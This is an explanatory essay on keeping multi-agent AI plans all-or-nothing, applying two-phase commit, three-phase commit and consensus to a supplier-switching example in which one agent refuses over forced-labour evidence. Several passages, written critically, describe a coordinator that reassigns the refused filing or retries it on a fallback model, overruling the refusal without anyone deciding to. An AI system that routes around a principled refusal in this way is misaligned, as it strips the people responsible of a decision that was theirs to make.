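# Keeping multi-agent AI actions all-or-nothing when any participant may refuse

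## A team of agents, an irreversible plan and one refusal

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task over many steps, using other software. In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) divide each step into the model's context, the action it takes and the feedback it receives. The action is usually a tool call, which is a request to another program to do something such as search a database, send an email or charge a card. A tool call can change the world outside the model, and the agent learns about the change only from the reply, which may be wrong. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) therefore distinguishes a tool's response from the true state of the world after the call.

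Agents also work in teams, sometimes with members from different vendors. Agent2Agent is an open standard for messages between them. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes the members as independent and "potentially opaque", meaning they can work together without access to one another's internal state. Such a team may take on a plan whose parts are useful only if all of them are completed. Some parts may be impossible to undo, and any member may refuse to do its part. Database engineers faced a similar problem decades ago, when one transaction had to change records on several machines and any machine could fail or reject the change.

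Suppose a company wants to switch suppliers and gives the job to three agents. The first cancels the contract with the old supplier. The second pays the new supplier a non-refundable deposit of 40,000 euros. The third files the import declaration and dispatches the truck. Each is a participant, meaning an agent or service that must carry out one part of a joint action. A coordinator, which can be a simple program, collects their answers and announces the outcome.

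The third agent then learns that the new supplier may use forced labour, and it declines to do its part. Whether or not it is right about the supplier, the effect on the plan depends mostly on when it refuses.

### The same refusal at three moments

Suppose the agent declines while the coordinator is still asking who is willing. The old contract is still in force, the 40,000 euros are still in the company's account and the truck is still in the yard. The coordinator calls off the plan, and the company loses only some time. Under the voting protocols that databases use, a single no at this stage stops every participant from going ahead.

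This works only if the other two have waited, and agents do not always wait. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the total exceeds the budget. The agent aborts and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the company or traveller it was booking for is left with a flight for a cancelled trip. The plan failed without any refusal, because the agent made both bookings before checking their total against the budget.

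Now suppose the third agent agrees, then finds the evidence an hour later, before anyone has acted. By then the coordinator has three yes votes and may already have sent the go-ahead, but the third agent cannot tell whether it has. The coordinator can still cancel the plan if the third agent's change of mind arrives before the decision to proceed has been durably recorded. After that, the other two agents may already be acting on a decision they had good reason to rely on.

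Databases deal with this by making each participant's agreement binding. Lampson (2020) explains in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* that when a transaction spans several systems, all of them must prepare and then wait to learn whether it committed. A prepared participant has voted yes and can no longer refuse on its own. This rule is unremarkable for a machine holding a bank balance, but it would require an agent that has just read about forced labour to stay ready to carry out an action it now objects to.

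In the last case, the first agent has sent the cancellation and the second has paid the deposit before the third finds a reason to refuse. Its refusal can now stop only its own part. The company has lost its old supplier, has no goods on the way, and has paid 40,000 euros to the firm the third agent objects to. This is partial execution, in which some parts of the joint action have taken effect and others never will.

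The company can ask the old supplier to take it back, and this kind of repair, called a compensation, may well work. But the old supplier decides, and it may have promised the capacity to another customer the morning the cancellation arrived. Trofimov and Novikov describe the same difficulty when an agent sends an offer and later withdraws it. If a supplier has already acted on the offer, withdrawing it does not reverse what the supplier did.

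### Refusal, inability, crash and silence

All the coordinator notices at first is that the import declaration has not appeared. At least four different situations look like that from outside.

| Situation | In the example | What reaches the coordinator | Could the declaration exist all the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The agent decides not to file because of the evidence | A stated no, perhaps with the reason | Only if the agent filed first and objected later |
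| Inability | The customs system turns down the agent's credentials | An error report | Seldom, though an error can follow a filing that went through |
| Crash | The agent's process dies partway | Nothing, or a notice from a supervising program | Yes |
| Silence | The deadline passes | Nothing | Yes |

Silence differs from the other cases because it describes the coordinator's state rather than the agent's. The agent may have crashed, its refusal may have been lost in the network, or its yes may just be late. Trofimov and Novikov make the same distinction for tool calls. They hold that an effect either occurred or did not, and that "unknown" describes the state of the program that made the call.

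They also consider what such a program can do next, and the deposit shows the risks. Suppose the second agent sends the payment and receives no acknowledgement. If it pays again and the first payment had gone through, the company has overpaid by 80,000 euros. If it assumes success and the payment had failed, the truck leaves for a supplier who has received nothing. With an ordinary refundable charge, it could also issue a refund at once, but it might refund a charge that never happened. Waiting avoids all of these errors but leaves the task unfinished. A database participant that crashes normally restarts and runs a recovery procedure that settles the outcome. A third-party tool runs no such procedure, so the outcome stays unknown until the tool offers a way to check it.

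Refusal and inability are easier to handle because both give the coordinator a clear no, and either can safely stop the plan if no agent has acted yet. But they call for different responses. When an agent's credentials fail, the coordinator can reasonably give the filing to another agent whose credentials work. If it does the same after a refusal, it is in effect looking for an agent that doesn't object to the forced labour or doesn't know about it.

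The interface determines whether a coordinator can tell the two apart. An older standard for messages between agents, from FIPA (the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents), listed agree, cancel, failure, not-understood and refuse as separate acts, and the definition of refuse in *ACL & Protocols* includes explaining why. Agent2Agent is less specific. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the reference documentation for the protocol, a task can end as completed, failed, canceled or rejected, and "rejected" applies to an agent that "can't or won't proceed". The agent can give its reason in a message, but a program that reads only the state will miss it. An agent may also reject a task either at the start or later, so the state alone doesn't show whether the agent has already acted.

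Other interfaces distinguish more carefully between a refusal and a missing answer. In the Model Context Protocol, a widely used interface between agents and outside tools, a user asked for input by a tool can accept, decline or cancel. Cancel covers cases where the user dismissed the question without choosing or the browser failed to load. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists "refusal" among the reasons a Claude model may stop, and a program receives it in a successful response rather than as an error. In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, described in *stop reasons*, an empty value means that no response came.

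So a program that checks can tell refusal from silence here, but it is less clear what it should do next. Anthropic's general advice is to read the refusal's details and "retry on a fallback model". That may suit a harmless question that the first model refused by mistake. In the supplier plan, however, a program that followed this advice automatically would send the import declaration to a second model, and might overrule the refusal without anyone having decided to do so.

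### What "all-or-nothing" asks for

The idea that either all three parts should take effect or none should is older than computing. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, took it from contract law, where "either all are bound by the contract or none are". His example is a Christian wedding, in which the minister asks whether anyone objects, then asks the bride and the groom in turn, and pronounces them married only if both say "I do". Parties who distrust each other may appoint an escrow officer to fill the minister's role, which is roughly the coordinator's role in the supplier plan. In computing, every transaction either commits, and all its actions take effect, or aborts, and none of their effects survive.

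Each ending of the supplier plan can be written as three digits, for the cancellation, deposit and import in that order, with 1 for a part that takes effect and 0 for a part that never does. All-or-nothing (databases call it atomicity) permits two of the eight possible endings, 111 and 000. It rules out the other six, including 110, which is how the plan ends after the late refusal. With *n* participants, it rules out 2ⁿ − 2. The condition applies to the final state, so agents acting one after another can take the plan through 100 and 110 as long as it then reaches 111.

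Since 000 is on the permitted list, a plan can be all-or-nothing without succeeding. When the third agent declines at the outset and the coordinator aborts, the company doesn't get its new supplier, but the requirement still holds. A coordinator that aborted every plan would satisfy it too. Usage in the agent literature can blur the distinction between committing and succeeding. Sun, Wang and Li let an agent's transaction commit only if it meets the conditions of the task and preserves certain rules about meaning, so for them a commit implies that the job went as it should. In the older sense, which is more useful for thinking about refusals, commit means only that every agent carries out its part.

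An all-or-nothing plan can still do harm. If all three agents do their part and the evidence turns out to be right, the plan ends in 111 and the company imports goods made with forced labour. Gray listed the requirement that a transaction obey the law as a separate property, called consistency. The forbidden ending can even be the better one. Once the deposit has gone, the third agent's refusal produces 110, and someone who cares more about forced labour than about 40,000 euros and a lost contract may still want it to refuse. There is a strong presumption in favour of all-or-nothing because half a plan is usually something nobody chose, but some refusals will outweigh it.

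"Real" actions, as Gray called them, make the requirement hard to meet because nobody can undo them once they have happened. His examples were cash dispensers and airplane wings. An abort can reverse a change to a database record, but it cannot recover cash that has been dispensed. If a plan contains such actions and any member may refuse, the obvious course is staging, which means preparing each action and holding it back until the group has decided.

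### How much today's agents can undo

Software for running agents often includes a way to return to an earlier checkpoint. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that this restores the agent's memory but does not undo an email, a booking or a remote update. In the supplier plan, the first agent would no longer remember cancelling the contract and might cancel it again. According to *Beyond Memory* (2026), which sets out a design for storing the state of long-lived agents, no protocol that runs locally can tie an irreversible action to an unrelated remote system so that both happen or neither does. The company's software therefore cannot, on its own, guarantee an all-or-nothing outcome that involves the systems of the old supplier, the bank and the customs office.

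It would help if agents could tell in advance which actions can be reversed. In July 2026 Trofimov and Novikov took a census of 98,291 tools on the servers they could reach through the official registry of the Model Context Protocol. The protocol lets a tool's maker attach four optional hints, one of which indicates whether the tool may be destructive. None of the four covers how to reverse an action, how to hold it back, or how to check whether it happened. More than half of the tools are labelled read-only, which makes the destructive hint irrelevant, and about a quarter carry no hint. Only 12.9 per cent of the tools carry a usable statement on whether they are destructive. Excluding one publisher that accounts for 45 per cent of the tools lowers that figure only to 11.7 per cent. The census covers what makers declare, and some tools surely behave better than their labels suggest, but an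 agent that has only the labels cannot rely on that.

Researchers have also given the problem little attention. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on agents whose behaviour depends on records kept from earlier sessions, and classifies 435 works by the operations they deal with. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. Only 27 offer any mechanism for rollback, and none report how often recovery succeeds or what resources it takes.

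The figure of 27 counts publications, and the 435 include benchmarks, other surveys and some older cognitive science, so it does not mean that 6 per cent of deployed agents can undo their actions. The rollback label is also a matter of judgement. A second coder labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first coder's labels, and the two agreed on 11 of the 19 that either marked for rollback. Ding and colleagues therefore call the number an estimate. Still, several of their search rounds deliberately targeted rollback and related topics, and even three times as many would be 81 works, less than a fifth of the total.

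The more serious problem for the supplier plan is that the 27 combines reverting a fact in the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues did not count the three separately, but they judge the last to be the rarest, and a company with a cancelled contract and a paid deposit would need that one.

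## Atomic commitment, a vote that one participant can stop

Since agents can undo so little afterwards, they have to settle whether a plan goes ahead before any of them acts on it. Database researchers call this problem atomic commitment. Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman (1987), in *Distributed Recovery*, a chapter of their textbook *Concurrency Control and Recovery in Database Systems*, define it by what a correct protocol must achieve. Each participant casts one vote, yes or no, and reaches one decision, commit or abort. The coordinator votes too, but in the supplier plan it has no part of its own to carry out, so assume it always votes yes. The protocol must then meet five conditions:

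1. Participants that reach a decision all reach the same one. The first agent can't decide to cancel the old contract while the third decides not to import.
2. A decision is final. Once the second agent has decided to commit, it can't switch to abort. If the company later wants its deposit back, it has to ask for it as a separate action.
3. Nobody decides to commit unless everyone voted yes. A no from the third agent is enough to keep the deposit in the company's account, however keen the other two are.
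4. If nothing fails and everyone votes yes, the decision is commit. This rules out the coordinator that aborts every plan, which would satisfy the other four.
5. After any failures that the protocol is meant to tolerate, everyone eventually decides, provided that someone repairs the failures and no new ones occur for long enough. If the third agent's server is down for an hour, the agent must be able to find out after restarting whether to file the declaration.

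Any participant can veto a commit because it needs a yes vote from all of them. A unanimous yes can still end in abort if something fails, for instance if the network loses one of the votes and the coordinator gives up waiting for it. The condition on failures is fairly modest, because an agent that crashes for good need never decide, and working agents may wait while a failure lasts.

All five conditions concern decisions, but the company cares about effects. In a database the difference is small, because a site that decides to commit then changes records it controls. In the supplier plan, all three agents could decide to commit and the bank could still decline the payment. The plan would then end as 101 even though all five conditions were met. An agent that votes yes therefore has to promise much more than its willingness to commit.

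### Two-phase commit, message by message

*Notes on data base operating systems* (Gray, 1978) contains an early description of two-phase commit, the protocol that most databases use for atomic commitment. The coordinator collects votes in the first phase and announces the outcome in the second.

In a run where all three agents agree, the coordinator first sends each of them a request to vote, along with the names of the other participants. Each agent checks whether it can do its part and writes a yes record to a log on storage that survives a crash before it sends its yes vote. Once the coordinator has all three votes, it writes a commit record in its own log and then sends each agent a commit message. The agents record the decision, carry out their parts and send acknowledgements. The coordinator keeps its record until the last acknowledgement arrives, in case an agent crashes and has to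 ask what the group decided.

The coordinator must write its commit record before sending any commit messages. Suppose it sent the messages first and crashed before writing the record. The second agent might receive its message and pay the deposit. The coordinator would then restart, find no decision in its log and abort, as the protocol requires, and the other two agents would stand down. The plan would end as 010. Similarly, an agent must record its yes vote before sending it. Otherwise, an agent that voted yes and crashed could find no record on restarting and conclude that it could still abort alone, while the others might be going ahead. The order doesn't matter for abort records, because a missing record leads to an abort anyway.

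The decision therefore becomes final when the coordinator writes the commit record. Bernstein and colleagues treat writing the record as the decision. At that moment no agent has received the outcome, the old contract is still in force and the 40,000 euros are still in the account, but a refusal that arrives even a second later is too late. If the coordinator crashes immediately after writing the record, it will find it on restarting and tell everyone to commit.

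Now suppose the third agent already has its evidence about forced labour when the request arrives. It records an abort, sends its no vote and is finished, without needing permission or a reply. The coordinator has two yes votes and one no, so it records an abort and tells the first two agents. They drop their preparations, and the plan ends as 000.

| Messages | All three agree | The third agent refuses |
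|---|---|---|
| Requests to vote | 3 | 3 |
| Votes | 3 | 3 |
| Decisions | 3 | 2 |
| Acknowledgements | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 8 |

For *n* participants, Bernstein and colleagues count 3*n* messages when all agree, excluding acknowledgements. If *r* participants refuse, the count falls to 3*n* − *r*, because those that voted no don't need to hear the result. In *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, Gray and Lamport (2004) count 3*n* − 1 for a successful run, because one participant starts their version of the protocol by sending its vote, so the coordinator doesn't have to request it.

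The zero in the table depends on presumed abort, which Lampson and Lomet's *A New Presumed Commit Optimization for Two Phase Commit* describes as the standard variant. Under presumed abort, the coordinator can delete its record of a plan as soon as the plan aborts. If an agent asks later about a plan that has no record, the coordinator answers "abort". A refusal therefore takes fewer messages than an agreement, but the work that the first two agents put into preparing is still wasted.

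### The right to abort alone

Each participant can abort on its own, for any reason or none, only until it votes yes. Dolev and Strong, in *Coordination Problems in Distributed Systems*, write that participants may "give up their right" to decide alone, and that they then guarantee to make their changes if the group commits. Designers of commit protocols have generally wanted participants to keep that right for as long as possible. *Transaction Management in the R\* Distributed Database Management System* (2016), a summary of work on an IBM research database, lists the greatest possible freedom to abort alone among the features of an ideal protocol.

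Gray and Lamport describe the same idea using four states. A participant starts in the working state, from which it can move to aborted at any time or to prepared by voting yes. A prepared participant can become committed only if all the others have also prepared. A prepared participant that hasn't learned the outcome can't safely guess it, and if the coordinator fails at that point, the participant may have to wait a long time.

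Silence before the vote is much less of a problem. If the request never reaches an agent, the agent can abort once its deadline passes. If an agent's vote never reaches the coordinator, the coordinator can abort too, because nobody can have committed yet. At this stage a refusal, a failed login, a crash and a lost message all safely end in an abort, so the protocol doesn't have to distinguish them. The company will still want to know which one occurred before it tries again.

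In Gray and Lamport's version, the coordinator can abort at any time before it commits, even after every participant has voted yes. Participants lose that freedom once they vote yes, but the coordinator can still release a third agent that votes yes and then changes its mind. Strictly, this breaks the fourth condition, since nothing failed and everyone voted yes. But it leaves no part of the plan half done, and a company might reasonably prefer it to holding the agent to its vote.

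The order of voting also affects who can refuse for longest. Bernstein and colleagues describe a linear variant in which each participant passes a yes or no to the next, and the last one decides. If the last participant receives a yes and agrees, the plan commits at once, so that participant never has to wait in the prepared state. For three agents this takes six messages instead of nine, but it is slower because the messages are sent one after another. A company that expects one agent to find problems late could put that agent last. But a no passed down the row doesn't show which agent refused, so the agent would have to send its reason with the no.

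In a decentralised variant, every participant sends its vote to all the others and works out the result for itself. That takes *n*² + *n* messages, or twelve for three agents, but two rounds of sending instead of three. Every agent also learns who refused.

### Can an AI agent be prepared?

In a database, a yes vote depends on the state of some records, not on the site's preferences. Bernstein and colleagues consider a site "ready and willing" to commit only if every value that the transaction read came from another transaction that has committed, and every value that it wrote is in stable storage. Bowen's IBM presentation *Transaction Manager Concepts* (2003) describes a yes vote as "prepared to Commit OR Abort", which requires the site to save the old values as well as the new. Dolev and Strong add that the site typically locks the resources involved, so that no other transaction can access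 them until the decision arrives. An agent that votes yes to the supplier plan would need to make similar promises about a contract, a bank account and a customs office.

One promise is that the information behind the vote is settled. A database can check mechanically whether a value comes from a committed transaction. The third agent, however, may have relied on a certificate from the new supplier, a news report and something the second agent told it. It can insist that the certificate be signed, but nobody marks a news report as final. If the second agent takes back what it said, the third agent's yes loses part of its basis. So an agent can keep this promise only for the more formal information it reads.

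Surviving a crash is easier, as long as the agent stores everything it needs before it votes. For the second agent, that means a finished payment order with the payee, the amount and a reference number. A note that it intends to pay is not enough. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* that a language model can respond differently to the same query. A restarted agent that reads its own note might therefore do something else, whereas an ordinary program can send the stored order without consulting the model again.

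The agent must also be able to abort. A database participant has often made its changes provisionally by the time it votes, so it needs the old values to undo them. An agent with an unsent payment order only has to delete it. This is the easiest promise to keep, as long as the agent has sent nothing. If the first agent prepared by asking the old supplier how much it would cost to leave, the supplier now knows that the company is considering it, and aborting can't undo that.

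A yes vote also promises that nothing will get in the way between the vote and the action. A database keeps this promise with locks, but agents have no real equivalent. The second agent can earmark 40,000 euros in the company's own books, but it can't stop the bank from freezing the account. The third agent can't ensure that a declaration the customs office would accept today will still be accepted tomorrow. Only the outside service can give such a guarantee, and only if it offers some kind of hold. This looks like the largest technical difference between a database's yes vote and an agent's. It affects the import declaration more than the cancellation, which the company mostly just has to send.

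A prepared participant also promises to obey the outcome. Experiments would have to show whether agents keep such promises, but the company can avoid relying on them. It can have each agent hand its stored action to a simple program when it votes, and have that program carry out the action when the commit message arrives. The plan then no longer depends on the third agent's cooperation after the vote. But if that agent learns about the forced labour an hour later, it can't hold back even its own part. An agent should at least know about this arrangement before it votes.

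The database proofs assume that a site either works correctly or stops. Bernstein and colleagues call this an idealisation and say their protocols' correctness depends on it. But an agent can go wrong while appearing to work. It may vote yes without checking anything, or prepare a declaration for the wrong goods. Two-phase commit would count that vote like any other, so an agent's yes vote needs an outside check, such as a program that confirms that the stored declaration matches the plan.

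### Why a majority is not enough

Systems that combine answers from several agents mostly use majority voting, according to Ruan and colleagues. Majority voting suits a different problem from atomic commitment, which distributed computing calls consensus. Classical consensus requires that all correct processes eventually decide on the same value and that one of them proposed it. This gives a dissenter no veto, so if two agents propose going ahead and a third proposes stopping, all three may still decide to go ahead.

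Three agents voting yes or no can produce eight combinations of votes, and atomic commitment requires an abort in the seven that include a no. Consensus fixes the outcome only when all three vote the same way, and allows either result in the other six cases. With *n* participants, a commit protocol must abort for 2ⁿ − 1 of the 2ⁿ combinations, while consensus fixes the result for two.

Dolev and Strong consider atomic commitment and consensus closely related but distinguish them on different grounds. They consider atomic commitment harder partly because it constrains participants that fail and then recover, while consensus doesn't restrict what a process does after it fails. In the supplier plan, a second agent that crashes with a payment order in storage must still follow the group's decision once it restarts. Dolev and Strong also note that researchers usually study consensus in settings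 where messages can take any length of time, so a process can't infer anything from silence.

Majority rule also has a practical problem for joint actions. Two agents can outvote the third, but they can't file its import declaration. If they go ahead and it declines to act, the plan ends as 110. Majority rule works when the group only needs an answer, because it can use the winning answer without the dissenter's help. Here the coordinator would have to find another agent to file the declaration, which would overrule the refusal in practice as well as in the vote.

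A majority also saves time by not waiting for everyone. Aegean, a protocol by Ruan and colleagues, stops once enough agents agree and cancels the reasoning of the others. The time saved can be large. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the fastest model took an average of 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest took 370.6. In the supplier plan, however, the slow agent may be the one still reading about the new supplier's factories, so a commit protocol has to wait for that agent's vote or abort when the deadline passes.

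Consensus can still be useful inside a commit protocol. Gray and Lamport's Paxos Commit uses a consensus algorithm to record each participant's vote on several machines, so that no single machine's failure loses it. The plan commits only if every participant's recorded vote is a yes. A majority of the recording machines settles what a participant's vote was, but it can't override a refusal. If the third agent sends a no, the machines can only record a no for it. If it sends nothing, a coordinator can enter a no on its behalf, but never a yes.

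### When a rejection is only advice

Some agent systems use the vocabulary of commitment with quite different rules. *Proxifield* (Tambwekar, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which agents comment on one another's plans before acting. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself. The system sends each proposal to other agents, usually one or two, chosen because they have relevant information or similar plans. Each recipient accepts the proposal, rejects it or counters with an alternative.

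If every recipient accepts, the agent commits to its proposal. After a rejection, a counterproposal or a missing reply, the proposing agent's model runs once more and chooses the final action. The model receives the objections but can keep its original proposal. Agents that the system didn't consult have no say. Proxifield therefore resembles two-phase commit when every recipient accepts, but a refusal doesn't force it to abort.

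Tambwekar and colleagues tested this on simulated drones searching for shipwreck survivors, where the rule makes sense because each drone's move is useful by itself and searching an empty square wastes only one turn. With 25 drones, Proxifield earned a reward of 28.0, against 13.2 for a version with a central coordinator. When each drone had an 80 per cent chance of dropping out during the mission, Proxifield still kept 73.6 per cent of its usual reward. An atomic rule over the whole swarm would have done badly here, because the required unanimity becomes impossible once any drone drops out. If each of 25 drones has even a 20 per cent chance of dropping out, the chance that all of them remain at the end is about 0.4 per cent.

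The supplier plan has the opposite structure, since its parts are worthless or harmful on their own. Under Proxifield's rule, the second agent would propose to pay the deposit, and the third might reject the proposal because of the forced labour. The model behind the second agent would then read the objection and decide whether to pay. It might well decide not to, but the third agent would only have given advice, and a company that had promised that agent a veto would have misdescribed its own system. The word "commit" in an agent framework's documentation doesn't show whether one agent can veto an action, so a developer has to check what happens after a single rejection.

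### Agents that revise their answers

Classical protocols also assume that participants don't change their votes after casting them. Ruan and colleagues argue that groups of language models break this assumption, because the agents keep revising their answers as they read each other's reasoning. In one of their examples, three agents answer a mathematics problem with 17, 17 and 13. After exchanging their reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13. A system that stopped at the first majority would have accepted 17, which was wrong.

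They also measured how often models change their answers after such an exchange. On 100 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the small model Llama 3.1-8B changed 64 answers and DeepSeek-R1 changed one. On 90 AIME problems, Llama changed 70 answers and DeepSeek-R1 changed 10. The revisions mostly helped, and Llama's MMLU score rose from 43 to 79 per cent. Both models are old, and an exam answer is not a vote on a plan, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would regret a yes vote. They do suggest that this depends heavily on the model, and that a weaker agent may be easily swayed by whatever it read last.

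One agent changing its mind after voting yes is enough to cause trouble for the whole group. If each of three agents independently had a one-in-nine chance of doing so, which is DeepSeek-R1's rate on AIME, at least one would change its mind in about 30 per cent of plans. At a rate of 1 in 100, this would happen in 3 per cent of plans.

To allow revision, Ruan and colleagues drop the requirement that everyone decide permanently on the same value. Their protocol can output several solutions in sequence, as long as each is at least as good as the one before. This makes sense for mathematics, where a correct answer can easily replace a wrong one. But it conflicts with the rule that a commit decision is final, and the second agent can't replace a payment with a better-informed decision not to pay.

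Much of the difficulty goes away if the agents revise their positions before they vote. The five conditions don't limit how often a participant may change its mind while it is still working. The coordinator can let the agents exchange evidence and call the vote only after their positions have held steady for a few rounds. Aegean includes a similar test, called a stability horizon. In the supplier plan, this would give the third agent a chance to raise its concerns while they can still stop everyone. It wouldn't help if a report about the factory appeared an hour after the vote.

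## Blocking after a yes vote

An agent that has voted yes must wait for the coordinator's decision before it does anything more. Bernstein and colleagues call this wait the uncertainty period. It starts when the participant sends its yes vote and ends when the participant can determine the outcome. The coordinator has no such period because it votes after receiving everyone else's votes. A participant could avoid the wait only by casting its vote and learning all the others at the same instant, which is generally impossible. The wait is normally short, but the coordinator may stop responding before it ends.

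### Two histories that look the same

In the supplier plan, suppose the third agent, which files the import declaration, votes yes at 10:00 and has heard nothing by 10:05. At least two things may have happened.

All three agents may have voted yes, and the coordinator may have written its commit record and told the first two agents, then crashed before telling the third. In that case, the first agent has cancelled the old contract and the second has paid the deposit.

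The second agent may instead have voted no because the bank had frozen the company's account. In that case, the coordinator recorded an abort and crashed before it told anyone. The old contract is still in force and nobody has paid anything.

The third agent's log contains the same entries in both histories: the request to vote and its own yes. Any decision it bases on that log will therefore be the same in both.

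| What the third agent does | If everyone voted yes | If the second agent voted no |
|---|---|---|
| Files the declaration | 111 | 001 |
| Withdraws | 110 | 000 |
| Waits | Can still end as 111 | Can still end as 000 |

The plan ends up half-done in one history if the agent files, and in the other if it withdraws. If the agent finds the forced-labour evidence at 10:03, it has a strong reason to withdraw, but the evidence doesn't help it tell which history it is in. Only waiting is safe in both, and this wait, called blocking, lasts until someone repairs the coordinator or the network.

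Restarting doesn't help either. Bernstein and colleagues treat a participant that crashes while uncertain as one that has set a very long deadline. When it restarts, it still has to find out what the group decided. In a database, it must also take back its write locks before resuming other work, so that no other transaction changes the same records in the meantime. Similarly, the second agent would have to keep the 40,000 euros earmarked until it learned the outcome.

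### What a deadline can settle

Before an agent has voted yes, a deadline is enough to decide the outcome. *Probabilistic, Resource-Aware, Asynchronous, Out-of-Order Choreographies* (2026) presents a way to program protocols whose steps depend on late or missing messages, and it includes a version of two-phase commit that uses such a deadline. The coordinator's test for each participant is true only if a yes arrives by the deadline. A no, a late yes or a missing vote makes the test false, and a single false result aborts the plan.

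A participant that has voted yes has no such safe default, even under presumed abort. That rule only determines how the coordinator answers when it finds no record of a plan, and the third agent still has to reach the coordinator to get that answer.

Even where a default is safe, someone has to choose the deadline. Bernstein and colleagues say it should cover the longest time a message can take to arrive, plus the time the recipient needs to process it and the time the reply takes to return. They thought database designers could usually find a value that works well most of the time. Choosing a deadline for agents is harder because a model may take seconds or minutes to answer, so an agent that is still working could miss a one-minute deadline and be counted as silent.

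In the protocol by Ruan and colleagues, the coordinator uses regular signals, known as heartbeats, to check whether an agent's process is still running, and a longer timeout to detect a model that has stalled partway through its answer. If enough healthy agents remain, the group continues without the missing one. A commit protocol can't do this, because the missing agent may be the one that has to file the declaration.

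Some systems give the missing agent's work to another agent instead. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for agents that act for different people or organisations, includes a test in which one agent stops responding. The system flags that agent and suspends its pending work, and another agent claims the work after getting approval. This suits work that nobody has started. But if the first agent stops responding after voting yes, it may already have received the commit message and paid the deposit, and a replacement would then pay another 40,000 euros. Whoever gives the approval would first need to establish that the first agent hasn't paid and can no longer do so.

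### Asking the other participants

The coordinator isn't the only process that may know the outcome. Its request to vote lists the other participants, so the third agent can ask them. Bernstein and colleagues call this cooperative termination. The agent that receives the question can be in one of three positions:

- It already knows the decision and passes it on.
- It hasn't voted yet. It then aborts at once and tells the third agent to do the same, which is safe because nobody can have committed without its vote.
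- It has voted yes and is waiting too, so it can't help.

In both histories above, asking solves the problem. If everyone voted yes, the first agent reports the commit and the third files its declaration. If the second agent voted no, it reports the abort.

If the coordinator crashes after collecting three yes votes but before sending any decision, all three agents are uncertain, and they can't learn from each other what it wrote in its log. The first and third agents also get stuck if the coordinator and the second agent both crash. They can establish that they both voted yes, but the second agent may have voted no, or it may have received a commit message and paid just before it crashed. Even if they know for certain that both processes have crashed, they can't tell which of these happened.

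Cooperative termination adds at most *n*(3*n* + 1)/2 messages for *n* participants, or 15 for three agents, so traffic is hardly an obstacle. With AI agents, wrong answers are a greater concern. If the first agent relies on its model and wrongly concludes that it hasn't voted, it may tell the third to abort while the second is paying. An ordinary program should read the answer from the log instead of having the model generate it.

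In 1987, Bernstein and colleagues thought blocking was rare enough in practice that it usually wasn't considered a big problem, and almost all the systems they knew of used some form of two-phase commit. Blocking can still cause serious problems when it does occur. *Two-Phase Transactions*, in the manual for the widely used database PostgreSQL, says that transactions should stay prepared only very briefly, but that outages may prolong this state. A prepared transaction keeps its locks the whole time, and the manual warns that leaving one for too long could in extreme cases force the database to shut down. Operators sometimes end the wait by committing or aborting the transaction by hand, at the risk of guessing wrong.

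### Skeen's condition and three-phase commit

Skeen (1981), in *Nonblocking Commit Protocols*, worked out what a protocol needs if the surviving participants are never to wait for a crashed one. He began with the simplest case, in which only one participant survives and has to decide from its own state alone. For each state it might be in, he listed the states that the others could be in at the same moment. A protocol is non-blocking exactly when two things hold for every participant:

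1. It is never in a state where another participant may have committed and another may have aborted.
2. It is never in a state where another participant may have committed while it doesn't yet know that everyone voted yes.

Two-phase commit breaks both rules. At 10:05 the third agent has voted yes but doesn't know how the others voted, and they may have committed or aborted.

Skeen's remedy, three-phase commit, adds a step between voting yes and committing. A participant at this step, which Bernstein and colleagues call committable, knows that everyone voted yes but hasn't committed. The coordinator collects the votes as before, and a single no still aborts the plan. If everyone votes yes, the coordinator sends each participant a pre-commit message reporting the unanimous vote. It waits for the participants to acknowledge this message before it commits and tells them to commit. This takes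 5*n* messages instead of 3*n*, or 15 instead of nine for three agents.

If the coordinator crashes, the survivors elect a replacement, which asks each for its state. If one has committed or aborted, the rest follow it. If all have voted yes but gone no further, the replacement aborts, which is safe because no participant commits while a working participant is still uncertain. If at least one is committable but none has committed, the replacement brings the others to the committable state and then commits. The supplier plan would therefore go ahead if the pre-commit message had reached only the first agent before the crash, but would end as 000 if it had reached none, even though all three agents voted yes.

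In Skeen's version, the replacement decides from its own state without asking the others for theirs. It first moves them to that state, so that if it crashes too, the next replacement will reach the same decision.

These rules depend on Skeen's assumptions that the network never fails and that it reliably reports any crash to the participants still running. A participant that gets no reply by the deadline can then be sure that the other one has crashed. Even so, if every process crashes, the first to recover may have to wait for the last one that crashed, because that one may have made a decision after the others stopped.

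### How a broken link splits the plan

Suppose the link to the third agent breaks just after that agent votes yes, but nothing has crashed. The coordinator has three yes votes, so it sends the pre-commit message, and the first two agents acknowledge it. The coordinator mistakes the third agent's silence for a crash and continues without it, as the protocol requires. The first agent cancels the contract and the second pays the deposit.

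The third agent has been waiting for a pre-commit message. When its deadline passes, it concludes that the other processes have crashed and elects itself coordinator. It can find only its own state, an unconfirmed yes, so it aborts. The plan ends as 110, the same result as after a late refusal, even though no agent refused.

Plain two-phase commit would have done better here, because the third agent would have waited until someone repaired the link, then learned of the commit and filed the declaration. A timeout that expires while the link still works can do the same damage as a broken link. Bernstein and colleagues count a deadline that is too short as a communication failure, and a deadline is more likely to be too short when agents take anywhere from seconds to minutes to respond. An ordinary program can acknowledge protocol messages for the agent without calling the model. That would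 remove much of this risk, but it would not help with a real network break.

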